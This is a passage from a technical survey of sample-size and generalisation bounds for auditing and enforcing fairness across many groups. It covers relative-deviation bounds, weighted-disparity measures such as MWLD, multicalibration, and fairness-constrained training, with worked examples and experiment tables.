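Even ±0.30 is wider than necessary for many classifiers. If the classifier accepts half the population, every member has Y = ½ or −½, so the variance is at most α/4 and the margin on the disparity falls to about ±0.15. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the group's 100 expected members gave ±0.136, so Bernstein's inequality is nearly as precise as a bound based on the group's own size.

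In practice, the auditor has to replace P(h) with the measured acceptance rate. This adds about α·√(L/2m) to the error in weighted disparity, and so only about √(L/2m), or 0.014 in this example, to the error in disparity.

Now divide the Bernstein margin by α:

error in disparity ≤ √( 2L/(αm) ) + 2L/(3αm).

The first term dominates once the expected group count αm is much larger than L. Both terms are largest for the smallest protected group, so it is enough to set α = α₀ and require the first term to be at most b. This gives m of order L/(α₀b²). With 1,024 groups, the union bound raises L to about 11. If all measured disparities are zero, about one million people, instead of 204 million, are enough to guarantee a disparity of at most 0.05 in every group of at least 1%.

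### The same saving for infinitely many groups

For infinite collections, the proof again compares the sample with a hypothetical second sample of the same size, but now accounts for group size. Each person in one sample is paired with a person in the other, and a coin toss decides whether the two swap places. A swap changes the difference between the two group counts only if exactly one of the pair belongs to the group. If the group has N members in the two samples together, at most N pairs matter, and the difference is a sum of at most N random signs. The probability that such a sum exceeds t√N is at most exp(−t²/2). The bound on the deviation, measured in units of √N, is therefore the same for large and small groups. A union bound over all the ways the groups can split the 2m people completes this step.

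Results of this kind are called relative-deviation bounds. Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, gives one with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every set A in a class satisfies

|P̂(A) − P(A)| ≤ 2·√( P̂(A)·Λ/m ) + 4Λ/m, where Λ = ln(3S/2δ)

and S is the largest number of ways the class can split 2m people. For a class of VC dimension d, S is at most (2m + 1)^d, so Λ is of order d·log m.

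Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, trace one-sided bounds to Vapnik and a sharper constant to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor in 1993. They report that these earlier proofs assumed, without proving it, that the number of heads in a series of coin tosses reaches its expected value with probability greater than one quarter, provided that the expected value exceeds one. Greenberg and Mohri had recently proved this, and Cortes and colleagues used the result to give full proofs in both directions. Portier's proof does not need this result, and it reduces a factor of 4 in front of S to 3/2. Since S appears inside a logarithm, the smaller factor barely changes the required sample size.

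To apply the bound to fairness, take A to be first the group g and then the accepted members of g. Neither set has a share above α, so both errors are of order √(αd/m), up to logarithms. The error in weighted disparity is of the same order, and dividing by α gives √(d/(αm)). To keep this below b for every group of size at least α₀, the auditor needs

m of order d / (α₀b²).

The next table compares the two requirements as multiples of d, before constants and logarithms.

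| Smallest protected group | Tolerated disparity | Original bound | Relative-deviation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 400,000,000 | 400,000 |

This saving was known in computational geometry, where the task is to estimate from a random subset how many points of a large set lie in a shape such as a half-plane. Har-Peled and Sharir (2009), in *Relative (p, ε)-Approximations in Geometry*, consider shapes containing at least a share p of the points and ask for a count within a relative error ε. Guaranteeing an absolute error of εp for every shape would achieve this, but requires a sample of order d/(ε²p²). Taking each shape's share of the points into account reduces the order to d·log(1/p)/(ε²p), which is smaller by a factor of roughly 1/p. Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017), in *Epsilon-approximations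 and epsilon-nets*, define a "sensitive" approximation, whose permitted error grows with the square root of a set's share, as the error for groups does here.

The bound of 9·√(D/n_g) for unweighted rates also comes from relative deviations. In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu bound the shares of g and of its accepted members, then divide one by the other. They only need to consider groups with more than 16D sampled members, because for smaller groups the bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true.

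The theorem has a second form, 7·√(D·r̂/n_g) + 16D/n_g, where r̂ is the group's measured rate. If the classifier accepted none of the sampled members, this bound reaches 0.05 with 320D members, whereas the first form needs 32,400D. Very low rates can therefore be estimated from fewer members, but the bound still depends on how many group members are in the sample.

Some current methods still give weaker guarantees for small groups because they divide by group size. One example is Zhang and colleagues' learning algorithm, which compares size-weighted losses. Its guarantee bounds a group's excess loss, the gap between the predictor's average loss on that group and that of the best available rule. The bound is of order n^(−2/5) divided by the group's share of the sample. Reducing it to 0.05 for a 1% group takes about 180 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more complicated,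 randomised predictor by Tosh and Hsu needs about 40,000 by the same calculation, because its error depends directly on the number of examples in the group.

### The factor that no proof can remove

The requirement d/(α₀b²) still contains one factor of 1/α₀, which is unavoidable. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and the classifier accepts either 45% or 55% of its members. An auditor who can estimate the group's acceptance rate to within less than 0.05 can tell which is true. People outside the group don't help distinguish the two cases, because the classifier treats them the same way in both. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/b² group members, or 400 when b = 0.05, and finding 400 members of a 1% group means sampling about 40,000 people.

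*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* uses this coin argument to prove a lower bound for calibration that also contains one factor of 1/α₀. Sun and colleagues show that, for learning a predictor that does well on every group, the logarithmic dependence on the number of groups cannot be improved in general.

The factor 1/α₀ arises because the auditor finds group members by sampling from the whole population. It disappears if the auditor can recruit members of the group directly. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the data needed for a statistical parity audit of two groups by the minimum number of samples from each. Direct recruitment is practical for a few groups, but not for 1,024 separate intersections.

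Better proofs and more data reduce ε, but they do not change γ. With γ = 0.02, a classifier can reject every member of a 1% group and still pass, even if the auditor has data on the entire population. To limit that group's disparity to 0.05, the auditor would have to set γ to 0.0005 or less. That would also limit a group containing half the population to a disparity of 0.001, which is so strict that in a sample of one million, a perfectly fair classifier that accepts half of everyone would fail on any given group of that size about one time in twenty. An auditor who wants the same limit on disparity for all groups above 1% should therefore compare each group's measured disparity with that limit directly, using a margin of error based on the number of people sampled from that group.

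## Could a different weight protect small groups better?

Multiplying disparity by group size is only one way to discount small groups. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, allow any weight w(g) between 0 and 1 and study the quantity

MWLD(w) = the maximum over all groups g of w(g) × |average loss in g − average loss overall|.

The loss is a score between 0 and 1 for each person, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If the loss is the decision itself, the gap between the two averages is the disparity β(g) in acceptance rates.

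Several fairness definitions differ only in their choice of w. Definitions that compare a few named groups, such as races or genders, give those groups weight 1 and all others 0. γ-subgroup fairness uses w(g) = α(g) for groups in the collection G and 0 for the rest. A method that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018 for data without recorded protected attributes gives weight 1 to every group above some size α₀ and 0 to smaller ones.

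If MWLD(w) is at most γ, a group's average loss differs from the overall average by at most γ/w(g). The next table compares four weights, with γ set for each so that this limit is 0.04 for a group containing half the population.

| Group size | Full weight, α | Square root, √α | Cut-off at 5% | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
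| 5% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2% | no constraint | 0.20 | no constraint | 0.04 |
| 1% | no constraint | 0.28 | no constraint | 0.04 |

The weight also determines how large a change in the population the guarantee covers. Khani and colleagues show that if a group's share grows from α(g) to w(g), the average loss rises by at most MWLD(w). With square-root weights, a 1% group could grow to 10% of the population and the bound would still hold. With full weights, the bound covers no growth, because w(g) is the group's present share.

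A cut-off treats all groups above it alike, but an auditor must then estimate which groups are above it. Suppose a group has a disparity of 0.4 and makes up either 4.99% or 5.01% of the population. With a cut-off at 5%, the disparity is ignored in the first case and counted in full in the second, and telling the two cases apart takes a sample of over a million people. An auditor can avoid this problem by also checking groups slightly below the cut-off.

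### Why equal weights fail

Equal weights would give every group the same protection, but Khani and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no method can estimate MWLD when every group of positive size has weight 1. The proof uses two populations that cannot be told apart using a sample.

In the simplest case, a classifier makes no mistakes in the first population, so MWLD is 0. The second population is the same except that one person in a million belongs to a type the classifier always gets wrong. Those people form a group with an average loss of 1, while the overall average is almost 0, so MWLD is almost 1. A sample of 10,000 from the second population contains none of them with probability 0.99. Such a sample looks exactly like one from the first population, so any estimator must be badly wrong about at least one of the two. No sample size avoids this problem, because the type can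 always be rarer.

The general proof starts from any population with MWLD below one half and adds two rare types, one with loss 0 and one with loss 1. At least one of these losses must differ from the overall average by one half or more, so MWLD rises to at least one half.

The impossibility arises because group size has no lower limit. Khani and colleagues attribute it to the demand for uniform convergence over all measurable functions, but the construction needs only one group, if that group can be arbitrarily small. Equal weights do work for a finite collection of groups if each makes up at least a known share of the population.

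### Weights between full and equal

Khani and colleagues then consider the weights w(g) = α(g)^k, with k between 0 and 1. Setting k = 1 gives full weighting and k = ½ gives the square root, while values near 0 approach equal weights. Their Theorem 1 states that the sample value of MWLD is within ε of the population value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample size is at least

C·log(1/δ) / ε^(2 + 2/k)

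for some constant C. The theorem covers every possible group, including groups defined by the true label or by unprotected attributes.

A sample of n people has 2^n − 1 non-empty groups, but sorting the people by loss reduces the search for the worst group to fewer than 2n candidates. If a group with above-average loss leaves out someone whose loss is higher than a member's, swapping the two increases the gap without changing the group's size, and therefore its weight. So the worst group must consist of the people with the highest losses or, if its loss is below average, those with the lowest.

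For example, take five people with losses 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.36. With k = 1, the worst group is the two people with the highest losses, whose weighted gap is 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176. Lowering k to ½ gives smaller groups relatively more weight, so the worst group becomes the single person with loss 1, whose weighted gap is √0.2 × 0.64 = 0.286, compared with 0.278 for the pair.

Khani and colleagues combine two bounds to show that the sample value is accurate. For one fixed group of size α, the error is at most about √(L/(nα)), where L = log(1/δ). This bound is useful for large groups. For small groups, they use the fact that a weighted gap can never exceed α^k. The worst case is the group size at which the two bounds are equal, where α^(2k+1) = L/n. The error is then (L/n)^(k/(2k+1)), and reducing it to ε takes about L/ε^(2+1/k) people.

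This is fewer than the theorem requires. The calculation covers the group that is worst in the population, which does not depend on the sample. The proof must also cover the group that looks worst in the sample. The appendix does this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the share of people with loss below u by about √(L/n) for all u at once. Dividing by the group's size to get its average loss gives an error of √(L/(nα²)). Balancing that against α^k raises the exponent from 2 + 1/k to 2 + 2/k.

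So the theorem loses accuracy for the same reason as the original bound for weighted disparity: both divide an error that doesn't depend on group size by group size. With the constants in the appendix, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 6.4 million people for k = 1 and 640 million for k = ½. But a much simpler argument works for k = 1. The worst group is everyone with above-average loss, and its weighted gap is half the mean absolute deviation of the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 220 people are enough to estimate this gap to within 0.1.

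### What protecting every group means

The maximum over all groups can be estimated from a sample, even though a search over unrestricted groups normally finds patterns that exist only in the sample. This is because a group here may depend on the true label, so "everyone the classifier got wrong" is a group in the population too. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, that is always the worst group when the classifier is right more than half the time and k is below 1.

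MWLD then depends only on the overall error rate. For a classifier with 10% errors and k = ½, it is √0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.28, whether the errors are spread evenly or all fall on one ethnic group. The guarantee covers every ethnic group, but only because it covers the worst possible group. To find out how protected groups fare, the auditor has to consider only groups defined by protected attributes.

### The square root for a limited collection of groups

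The sorting argument no longer applies to a limited collection, but bounds on each group's own rate do. Take the 1,024 intersections of ten binary attributes and one fixed classifier. By the union bound, the margin for a group's acceptance rate is about √(10.6/(2n_g)). In a sample of 10,000, multiplying by the square root of the group's measured share, √(n_g/10,000), gives

√(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023.

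The group count cancels, as it did with full weighting. The error in the overall acceptance rate adds at most another 0.023, so every square-root-weighted disparity is accurate to within 0.05, however small the group.

*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* proved in 2019 that, for infinite collections of bounded VC dimension d, the error in unweighted rates is uniformly bounded by a term of order √(d·log m/n_g). Multiplying by √(n_g/m) leaves an error of order √(d·log m/m) for every group. Using true instead of measured shares adds an error of the same order, by the relative-deviation bounds. Square-root weighting therefore converges nearly as fast as full weighting, but it discounts a 1% group by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

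The square root is also the weakest discount that keeps that rate. Sampling noise in a group's disparity is proportional to 1/√α, so multiplying by √α makes the noise about equal for groups of all sizes. With a weight of α^k and k below ½, the weighted noise is proportional to α^(k−½) and grows as groups shrink. Balancing this noise against the trivial bound α^k gives a required sample of order 1/ε^(1/k), up to logarithms and the VC dimension.

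The same reasoning improves the exponent in Theorem 1, because the worst groups there are those with loss above or below some cut-off, and such groups form a class of VC dimension at most 2. A group's average loss equals the average, over all cut-offs v between 0 and 1, of the share of its members with loss above v, so a bound on all these shares also bounds the average loss.

| k | Theorem 1 | The two simpler bounds alone | Keeping the weight and the group count |
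|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| 1/2 | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| 1/4 | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| 1/10 | 1/ε²² | 1/ε¹² | 1/ε¹⁰ |

No proof can do much better than the last column for small k. With k = 1/10, a group containing one person in ten billion still has a weight of 0.1, and a sample of 100 million will miss it with probability 0.99. If the classifier always fails that group's members and nobody else, MWLD is 0.1, but a sample that misses the group looks the same as if MWLD were 0. Any estimate from such a sample is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. As k approaches 0, the required sample grows without limit, which is the impossibility result for equal weights.

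Square-root weighting also makes it easier to turn a weighted guarantee into one for a group's own disparity. To keep the estimation error in disparity below b for every group of size at least α₀, the weighted error must be below b√α₀, which requires a sample of order d/(α₀b²) people. With full weighting, dividing the original bound by group size gave order d/(α₀²b²), and removing the extra factor of 1/α₀ took a separate analysis by group size.

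However, changing a small group's weight tells the auditor nothing more about that group. In the example with 1,024 groups, a 1% group's disparity is known to within about 0.25 under any weighting, because the sample contains only 100 of its members. With square-root weighting, a single threshold γ gives each group an allowance proportional to its sampling noise.

### The variance of the loss

For k = ½ there is a close connection to an ordinary statistic. Proposition 2 of Khani and colleagues states that, for M = MWLD(√α) over all groups,

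M ≤ standard deviation of the loss ≤ M·√(2 − 4 ln M).

The first inequality holds because the total variance of the loss is the variance within the group and its complement plus the variance between their averages. The variance between the averages is at least α(g) times the square of the group's gap, so √α(g) times the gap cannot exceed the standard deviation of the loss.

The second inequality holds because large deviations from the average loss are rare. People whose loss exceeds the average by at least u form a group with a gap of at least u, so their share of the population is at most M²/u². The same bound applies to people whose loss is at least u below the average. Together, these bounds keep the variance small. For M = 0.1, the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and about 0.33.

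An auditor can therefore put a limit on every group's loss without specifying the groups. Khani and colleagues cite a theorem of Maurer and Pontil that the measured standard deviation of the loss is within √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) of the true one, or about 0.027 for 10,000 people at 95% confidence. But the limit on a group's loss is often weak. If the overall error rate is 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, and a group with a quarter of the population could have an error rate as high as 70%. For groups below about 11% of the population, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection.

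Much of the loss variance may have nothing to do with protected attributes. Khani and colleagues therefore define the coarse loss variance as the variance of the average losses of groups of people with the same protected attributes. If a classifier misclassifies everyone wearing a hat and nobody else, and hats are equally common in every protected group, the loss variance is positive but the coarse loss variance is zero.

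The coarse version needs more data. Two attributes with 20 values each give T = 400 combinations, and any set of combinations counts as a group, so there are 2^400 − 1 groups. The error of the coarse loss variance shrinks like √(T/n) instead of √(1/n). Noise in small combinations also inflates the sample estimate. If a classifier has a 10% error rate in all 400 combinations, the true variance is zero, but in a sample of 10,000 the standard deviation of error rates across combinations will be about 0.06.

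### Experiments on four data sets

Khani and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to four common fairness data sets: 1,994 US communities (predicting crime rates), 48,842 people in census data (income), 1,000 German credit applicants (credit rating) and 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data (reoffending). They plotted MWLD for k = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As k fell, the gap between training and test MWLD grew and the worst group shrank, as the theory predicts. On the COMPAS data, low values of k gave tighter limits for small groups, and high values did so for large groups.

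They also trained classifiers with a penalty on loss variance, computed separately for people with each true label. The penalty halved the loss variance and raised average loss by 2–3%. Penalising the coarse version instead halved the coarse loss variance and raised average loss by 1–2%. On the German and communities data, a mild penalty on loss variance reduced average loss as well. Average loss did not fall on the two larger data sets, which have few attributes relative to the number of people.

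For COMPAS, the coarse penalty reduced the difference in false positive rates between black and white defendants from 18 percentage points to 2, and the difference in false negative rates from 30 to 10. Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.1%. An earlier method by Hardt and colleagues reduced both differences to one point, but its accuracy was 64.5%. This comparison involved only two groups, both large, so it provides little evidence about small intersections.

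### Later uses of the square root

Later work on multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group, adopted square-root weighting. The usual definition weights a group's error by its size, and Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* that a predictor can satisfy this definition and still be poorly calibrated for minorities. Their algorithm keeps each group's size-weighted error below ε√α(g) instead of ε, so the error within the group is at most ε/√α(g).

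Their algorithm returns a deterministic predictor, which always gives the same person the same probability, and needs a sample of order 1/ε⁴. The best deterministic algorithm then known for the usual definition needs 1/ε³. Haghtalab and colleagues call the stronger guarantee "(almost) free", though at ε = 0.01 the two orders differ by a factor of 100. For small groups, the square-root version can save data, but only if the predictor has to be deterministic. To limit the error to 0.1 within a group that makes up 1% of the population, the deterministic algorithm for the usual definition needs ε = 0.001 and about a billion people, ignoring constants and logarithms. The square-root version needs ε = 0.01 and about 100 million. A randomised predictor can meet the usual definition with a sample of order 1/ε², or about a million people here.

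Equal weights become possible if the learner can sample from each group directly, and Haghtalab and colleagues also give algorithms for that case. But full weighting remains common in theoretical work. Both *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) define a group's error without dividing by its size.

The clearest practical evidence for square-root weighting comes from researchers at Meta. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's calibration error by the standard deviation it would have if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, then takes the maximum over groups. This weights each error roughly by the square root of group size. The researchers tested the metric on predictions of which households owned a tablet computer, using census data from 134,094 Californian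 households and up to 1,000 groups, some with as few as ten members.

Recalibrating the model reduced its calibration error on the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, and the weighted metric fell from 0.057 to 0.017. But with equal weights, the maximum across groups rose from 0.41 to 0.53, which would have made the model look worse. The groups responsible were so small that chance alone would produce average errors of about 0.2, and a search over hundreds of such groups will find much larger errors. Some of these groups may still have been badly calibrated, but the equal-weight maximum could not show which ones.

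Guy and colleagues acknowledge that their metric tends to hide small groups when calibration is poor overall. In the Californian example, its value before recalibration equalled the error for the whole population, so it did not single out any smaller group.

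## Does the guarantee survive when the classifier is trained to satisfy the constraint?

Constrained training uses the same sample to fit a classifier and to measure its fairness, whereas an auditor can usually test the classifier on data that played no part in building it. Suppose a classifier accepts half the population but only 30% of one group, and the sample contains 50 members of that group. The chance that it accepts at least 25 of them, and so appears to treat the group no worse than average, is about 1 in 400, so an auditor who tests only this classifier will rarely be misled. But if a training algorithm can choose among 1,000 classifiers that are all this unfair, and their decisions within the group are unrelated, there is about a nine in ten chance that at least one will pass by luck, and the fairness constraint will make the algorithm discard those that fail.

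A guarantee for a trained classifier must cover every classifier that the algorithm could have returned. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a gap between training and test fairness for every constrained method tested. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) concludes that training-set fairness carries over only if the classifier does not adapt too much to the sample and no group's share of the population is close to zero.

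### A few fixed groups

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, consider a small number of groups named in advance, such as those defined by race or sex, and do not weight disparity by group size. On the population, their problem is to find the randomised classifier Q with the lowest error among those with β(g) ≤ c for every group g. Since they have only a sample, they solve

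minimise the measured error of Q, subject to β̂(g) ≤ c + ε_g for every group g.

The slack ε_g allows for sampling noise. Let Q* be the solution to the population problem with c = 0, and suppose it accepts half of all men and half of all women. In a sample it might accept 52% of the men and 49% of the women. Requiring equal rates in the sample would exclude Q* and might leave only much less accurate classifiers. In an extreme example from *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), the sample contains two people from one group and three from another, all with the same true label. A deterministic classifier can then match the two groups' rates only by accepting all five people or rejecting all five.

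The slack must be large enough that, with high probability, every classifier's measured disparity is within ε_g of its true disparity. Q* has a true disparity of at most c, so its measured disparity is at most c + ε_g and it satisfies the relaxed constraint. The trained classifier has the lowest measured error of all classifiers that satisfy this constraint, so its measured error cannot exceed that of Q*. Its measured disparity is also at most c + ε_g, so its true disparity is at most c + 2ε_g.

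The required slack depends on how many people each rate is based on. If n_j people count towards rate j, uniform convergence gives an error of at most

s(n_j) = 2R(n_j) + 2/√n_j + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n_j ).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class of classifiers, which measures how closely some classifier in the class can match labels assigned by coin toss. It is near 1 for a class that can fit almost anything, and for a class of VC dimension d it shrinks like √(d/n), up to a logarithm. Disparity in acceptance rates involves the group's rate and the overall rate, so ε_g = s(n_g) + s(m). If the algorithm compares J rates, then with probability at least 1 − (J + 1)δ,

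β(g) ≤ c + 2s(n_g) + 2s(m) for every group g,

and the trained classifier's true error exceeds that of Q* by at most 2s(m). Both bounds also include an optimisation error, which more computation can reduce. Accuracy therefore depends on the whole sample, but each group's fairness depends on its own count.

The proof largely follows an earlier analysis of equalised odds by Woodworth and colleagues. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups, so the sample size for each rate is the number of sampled group members with the relevant label. Woodworth and colleagues compared rates within groups because a definition based on shares of the whole population would let a predictor be arbitrarily unfair to a rare group.

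With two groups, c = 0, a sample of 10,000 and 95% confidence, the terms without R alone allow a disparity of 0.17 for a group of 5,000, 0.30 for one of 1,000 and 0.79 for one of 100. The complexity term is often larger. For linear thresholds over 19 attributes (VC dimension 20), a standard estimate of 2R is about 0.89 for a group of 1,000, which makes the bound useless. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the margin on the acceptance rate of a group of 1,000 was only ±0.043.

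Replacing an exact parity requirement with an inequality that allows slack can also change the best classifier in ways that are hard to predict, as Barthakur and Chamon (2025) point out in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. They prove that a penalty-based method can approximate the lowest achievable loss under exact equality constraints if the model class is rich enough and the loss functions are smooth enough. An accept-or-reject decision is not smooth, so applying the theorem to acceptance rates requires a smooth substitute.

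To solve their sample problem, Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly train ordinary classifiers with losses that differ from person to person. After each round, the algorithm raises the penalty on constraints that the classifiers have violated so far. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random. A penalty of λ on a group's acceptance rate adds roughly λ divided by the group's share of the sample to the loss for accepting each member. For a 1% group, that is 100λ per person. An unweighted constraint can therefore make a few dozen people dominate training, so noise in their data has a large influence on the classifier.

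Agarwal and colleagues trained on a random 75% of each data set and measured fairness on the remaining 25%. They used census data on income, the COMPAS data, law school records and Dutch census data on occupations, with between 7,918 and 60,420 people in each set. Almost all the methods they compared substantially reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, and theirs generally matched or beat the others. They tried slack values from 0.001 to 0.1, using the same value for every group rather than setting it according to group counts. No experiment had more than four groups, so the results provide little evidence about small intersections.

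### Enforcing constraints on separate data

A rich class of classifiers makes the bound large because the algorithm chooses from the whole class using the same data used to measure fairness. Woodworth and colleagues avoid this by training a classifier under approximate constraints on one half of the data, then correcting it using the other half. With two groups, the correction consists of only four probabilities, the chance of a final positive decision for each combination of group and original prediction. Fitting so few numbers leaves little room for overfitting, however complex the original classifier is.

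The correction cannot replace constraints during training. In an example by Woodworth and colleagues, a protected attribute predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and another feature does so 90% of the time. Unconstrained training produces a classifier that uses only the protected attribute. To satisfy equalised odds, the corrected classifier must ignore that attribute, its only input, so it is wrong half the time. A classifier that used the other feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%.

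Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, extend the split to constraints that have no simple correction. Their method fits the model on a training set with given penalties for violating the constraints, then measures the violations on a separate validation set and adjusts the penalties. The validation data affect the model only through one penalty per constraint and a weight on the original objective.

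For the proof, they restrict the penalties to a finite grid. Each grid point leads to one model, which depends only on the training set. The list of candidate models is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and a union bound over the list is enough. With k constraints, the error in every measured constraint is at most

B·√( (k·ln(10B′/τ) + ln(2k/δ)) / 2n_val ),

where n_val is the size of the validation set, τ is the optimisation tolerance, B is the range of the quantity averaged in each constraint, and B′ limits the size of the losses. The complexity of the model does not appear. With four constraints, B′ = 10 and τ = 0.01, the formula allows for 10^16 candidates, but the logarithm of that number is only 37. By comparison, one of the neural networks in their experiments has more than 6,000 weights.

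The bound still depends on group size, through B. Writing a group's acceptance rate as an average over everyone means dividing each member's decision by the group's share of the population, so B is 10 for a 10% group. With 10,000 validation people and the values above, the bound allows an error of up to 0.46. But because the candidates do not depend on the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the group's own 1,000 members. Adding the error in the overall rate gives a bound of about 0.19 for a model of any complexity.

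Setting aside a validation set leaves less data for fitting the model, and the bound on the model's loss still depends on the complexity of the full class. The guarantee that the constraints nearly hold also requires that some model satisfy them by a margin. Without such a model, the violations on new data will still be close to those on the validation set, but both may be large.

Cotter and colleagues tested simplified versions of the method, which have no proven guarantee, on four real data sets. They compared them with training on all the data at once, and measured error and fairness on held-out test data. The table shows averages over 100 runs for one version. A violation is the largest amount by which the classifier exceeded any constraint, and a negative value means it met them all with some margin.

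| Data set | Error, no constraints | Violation | Error, one data set | Violation | Error, separate data | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.142 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.022 | 0.199 | −0.008 |
| Business records | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| Census income | 0.156 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.004 |

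COMPAS is the clearest case of overfitting. Without constraints, the network's violation was 0.004 on the training data but 0.046 on the test data. Enforcing the constraints on the same training data barely helped because there was almost no violation to correct. Enforcing them on a separate validation set gave a violation of −0.003 on that set and 0.004 on the test set, but error rose by 2.5 percentage points. On the business records, a Google data set for matching descriptions of the same company, using separate data made almost no difference.

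Cotter and colleagues chose neural networks that were larger than necessary because they overfit, and in a simulation the benefit was greatest for the largest networks. These results may therefore overstate the benefit for simpler models. They also did not test whether a stricter constraint on the full data set would have achieved the same test fairness with less loss of accuracy. There were few groups, and most were large. In Communities and Crime, for example, each group contained the communities either above or below the median share of one racial group.

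*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for numerical predictions. The method uses unlabelled data to correct an existing predictor, and the bound on the remaining unfairness does not depend on how good that predictor was.

### Many overlapping groups

Keeping a separate penalty for each of a million groups is impractical, so the training algorithm of Kearns and colleagues searches for one badly treated group at a time. It treats training as a game between a Learner, which chooses classifiers, and an Auditor, which chooses groups. In each round, the Learner finds a classifier that minimises error plus the penalties accumulated so far. The Auditor then searches for the group with the largest weighted disparity under the Learner's current mixture of classifiers. If that disparity exceeds γ, the Auditor places a penalty of size C on the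 group.

Because the constraints are on weighted disparity, the penalty per person is not divided by the group's share. For a member of a 1% group, the penalty on a decision is at most about C, compared with 100C under an unweighted constraint.

At an approximate equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by more than ν. Kearns and colleagues prove that the Learner's mixture then has a measured error within 2ν of the best possible under the constraints, and that every measured weighted disparity is at most

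γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

To see why, suppose the group with the largest disparity exceeds γ by s. The Auditor could have placed its whole penalty on that group, adding Cs to the Learner's loss. The Learner could have kept its loss to at most 1 by choosing a classifier that satisfied every constraint. Each side is within ν of its best result, so Cs cannot exceed 1 + 2ν.

This result holds on the sample, and the uniform convergence theorem for weighted disparity, which also covers mixtures, extends it to the population. If the theorem's error is ε, every true weighted disparity is at most γ + (1 + 2ν)/C + ε. Relaxing the sample constraint again, here to γ + ε, keeps the best population-fair mixture feasible but raises this limit by another ε. The same slack works for groups of every size, but it protects small groups only as much as the weighted definition does.

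Kearns and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, finding the worst-treated group is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for simple collections of groups, such as those defined by linear thresholds. Their algorithm with a proven running time assumes a perfect solver for this search and for the Learner's problem. Even with such solvers, its formula gives about 66 billion rounds for 1,994 records, ν = 0.01 and 95% confidence. In their experiments they used a simpler method, fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. This converges to an equilibrium in the limit, but there is no known bound on how long this takes. They also replaced the perfect solvers with linear regression. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) lists the Learner–Auditor algorithm as part of the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360.

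In their first experiment, Kearns and colleagues used the Communities and Crime data to predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime. They constrained false positive rates across the linear threshold groups over 18 protected attributes, most of which relate to race. By varying γ, they obtained classifiers ranging from an error of about 0.21 with no measured unfairness to an error of 0.12 with a weighted disparity of 0.025. Even the fairest classifier did better than always predicting low crime, which gives an error of about 0.30.

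The experiment used the 1,994 training records as the entire population, so it provides no evidence about new communities. Even on those records, the equilibrium theorem does not guarantee the low unfairness that was measured. With C set to 10, the term (1 + 2ν)/C is at least 0.1, which is four times the largest unfairness on the curve.

A follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, added three data sets, on law students, school pupils and census income, with between 396 and 2,053 records each. It compared the subgroup algorithm with a version of the method of Agarwal and colleagues that constrained only groups defined by single attributes. The single-attribute version left much more subgroup unfairness on three of the four data sets, but did about as well as the subgroup algorithm on the law school data. The number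 of protected attributes doesn't explain the difference, because the law school data had four and the census data, where the gap was large, had three.

On Communities and Crime, the largest weighted disparity fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose members with true label 0 make up 10% of the records, this drop lowers the largest possible false positive disparity from 26 percentage points to 5. If they make up only 1%, a weighted disparity of 0.005 still allows a false positive disparity of 50 points. The algorithm did not always converge. On the census data it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, although it had already produced useful classifiers.

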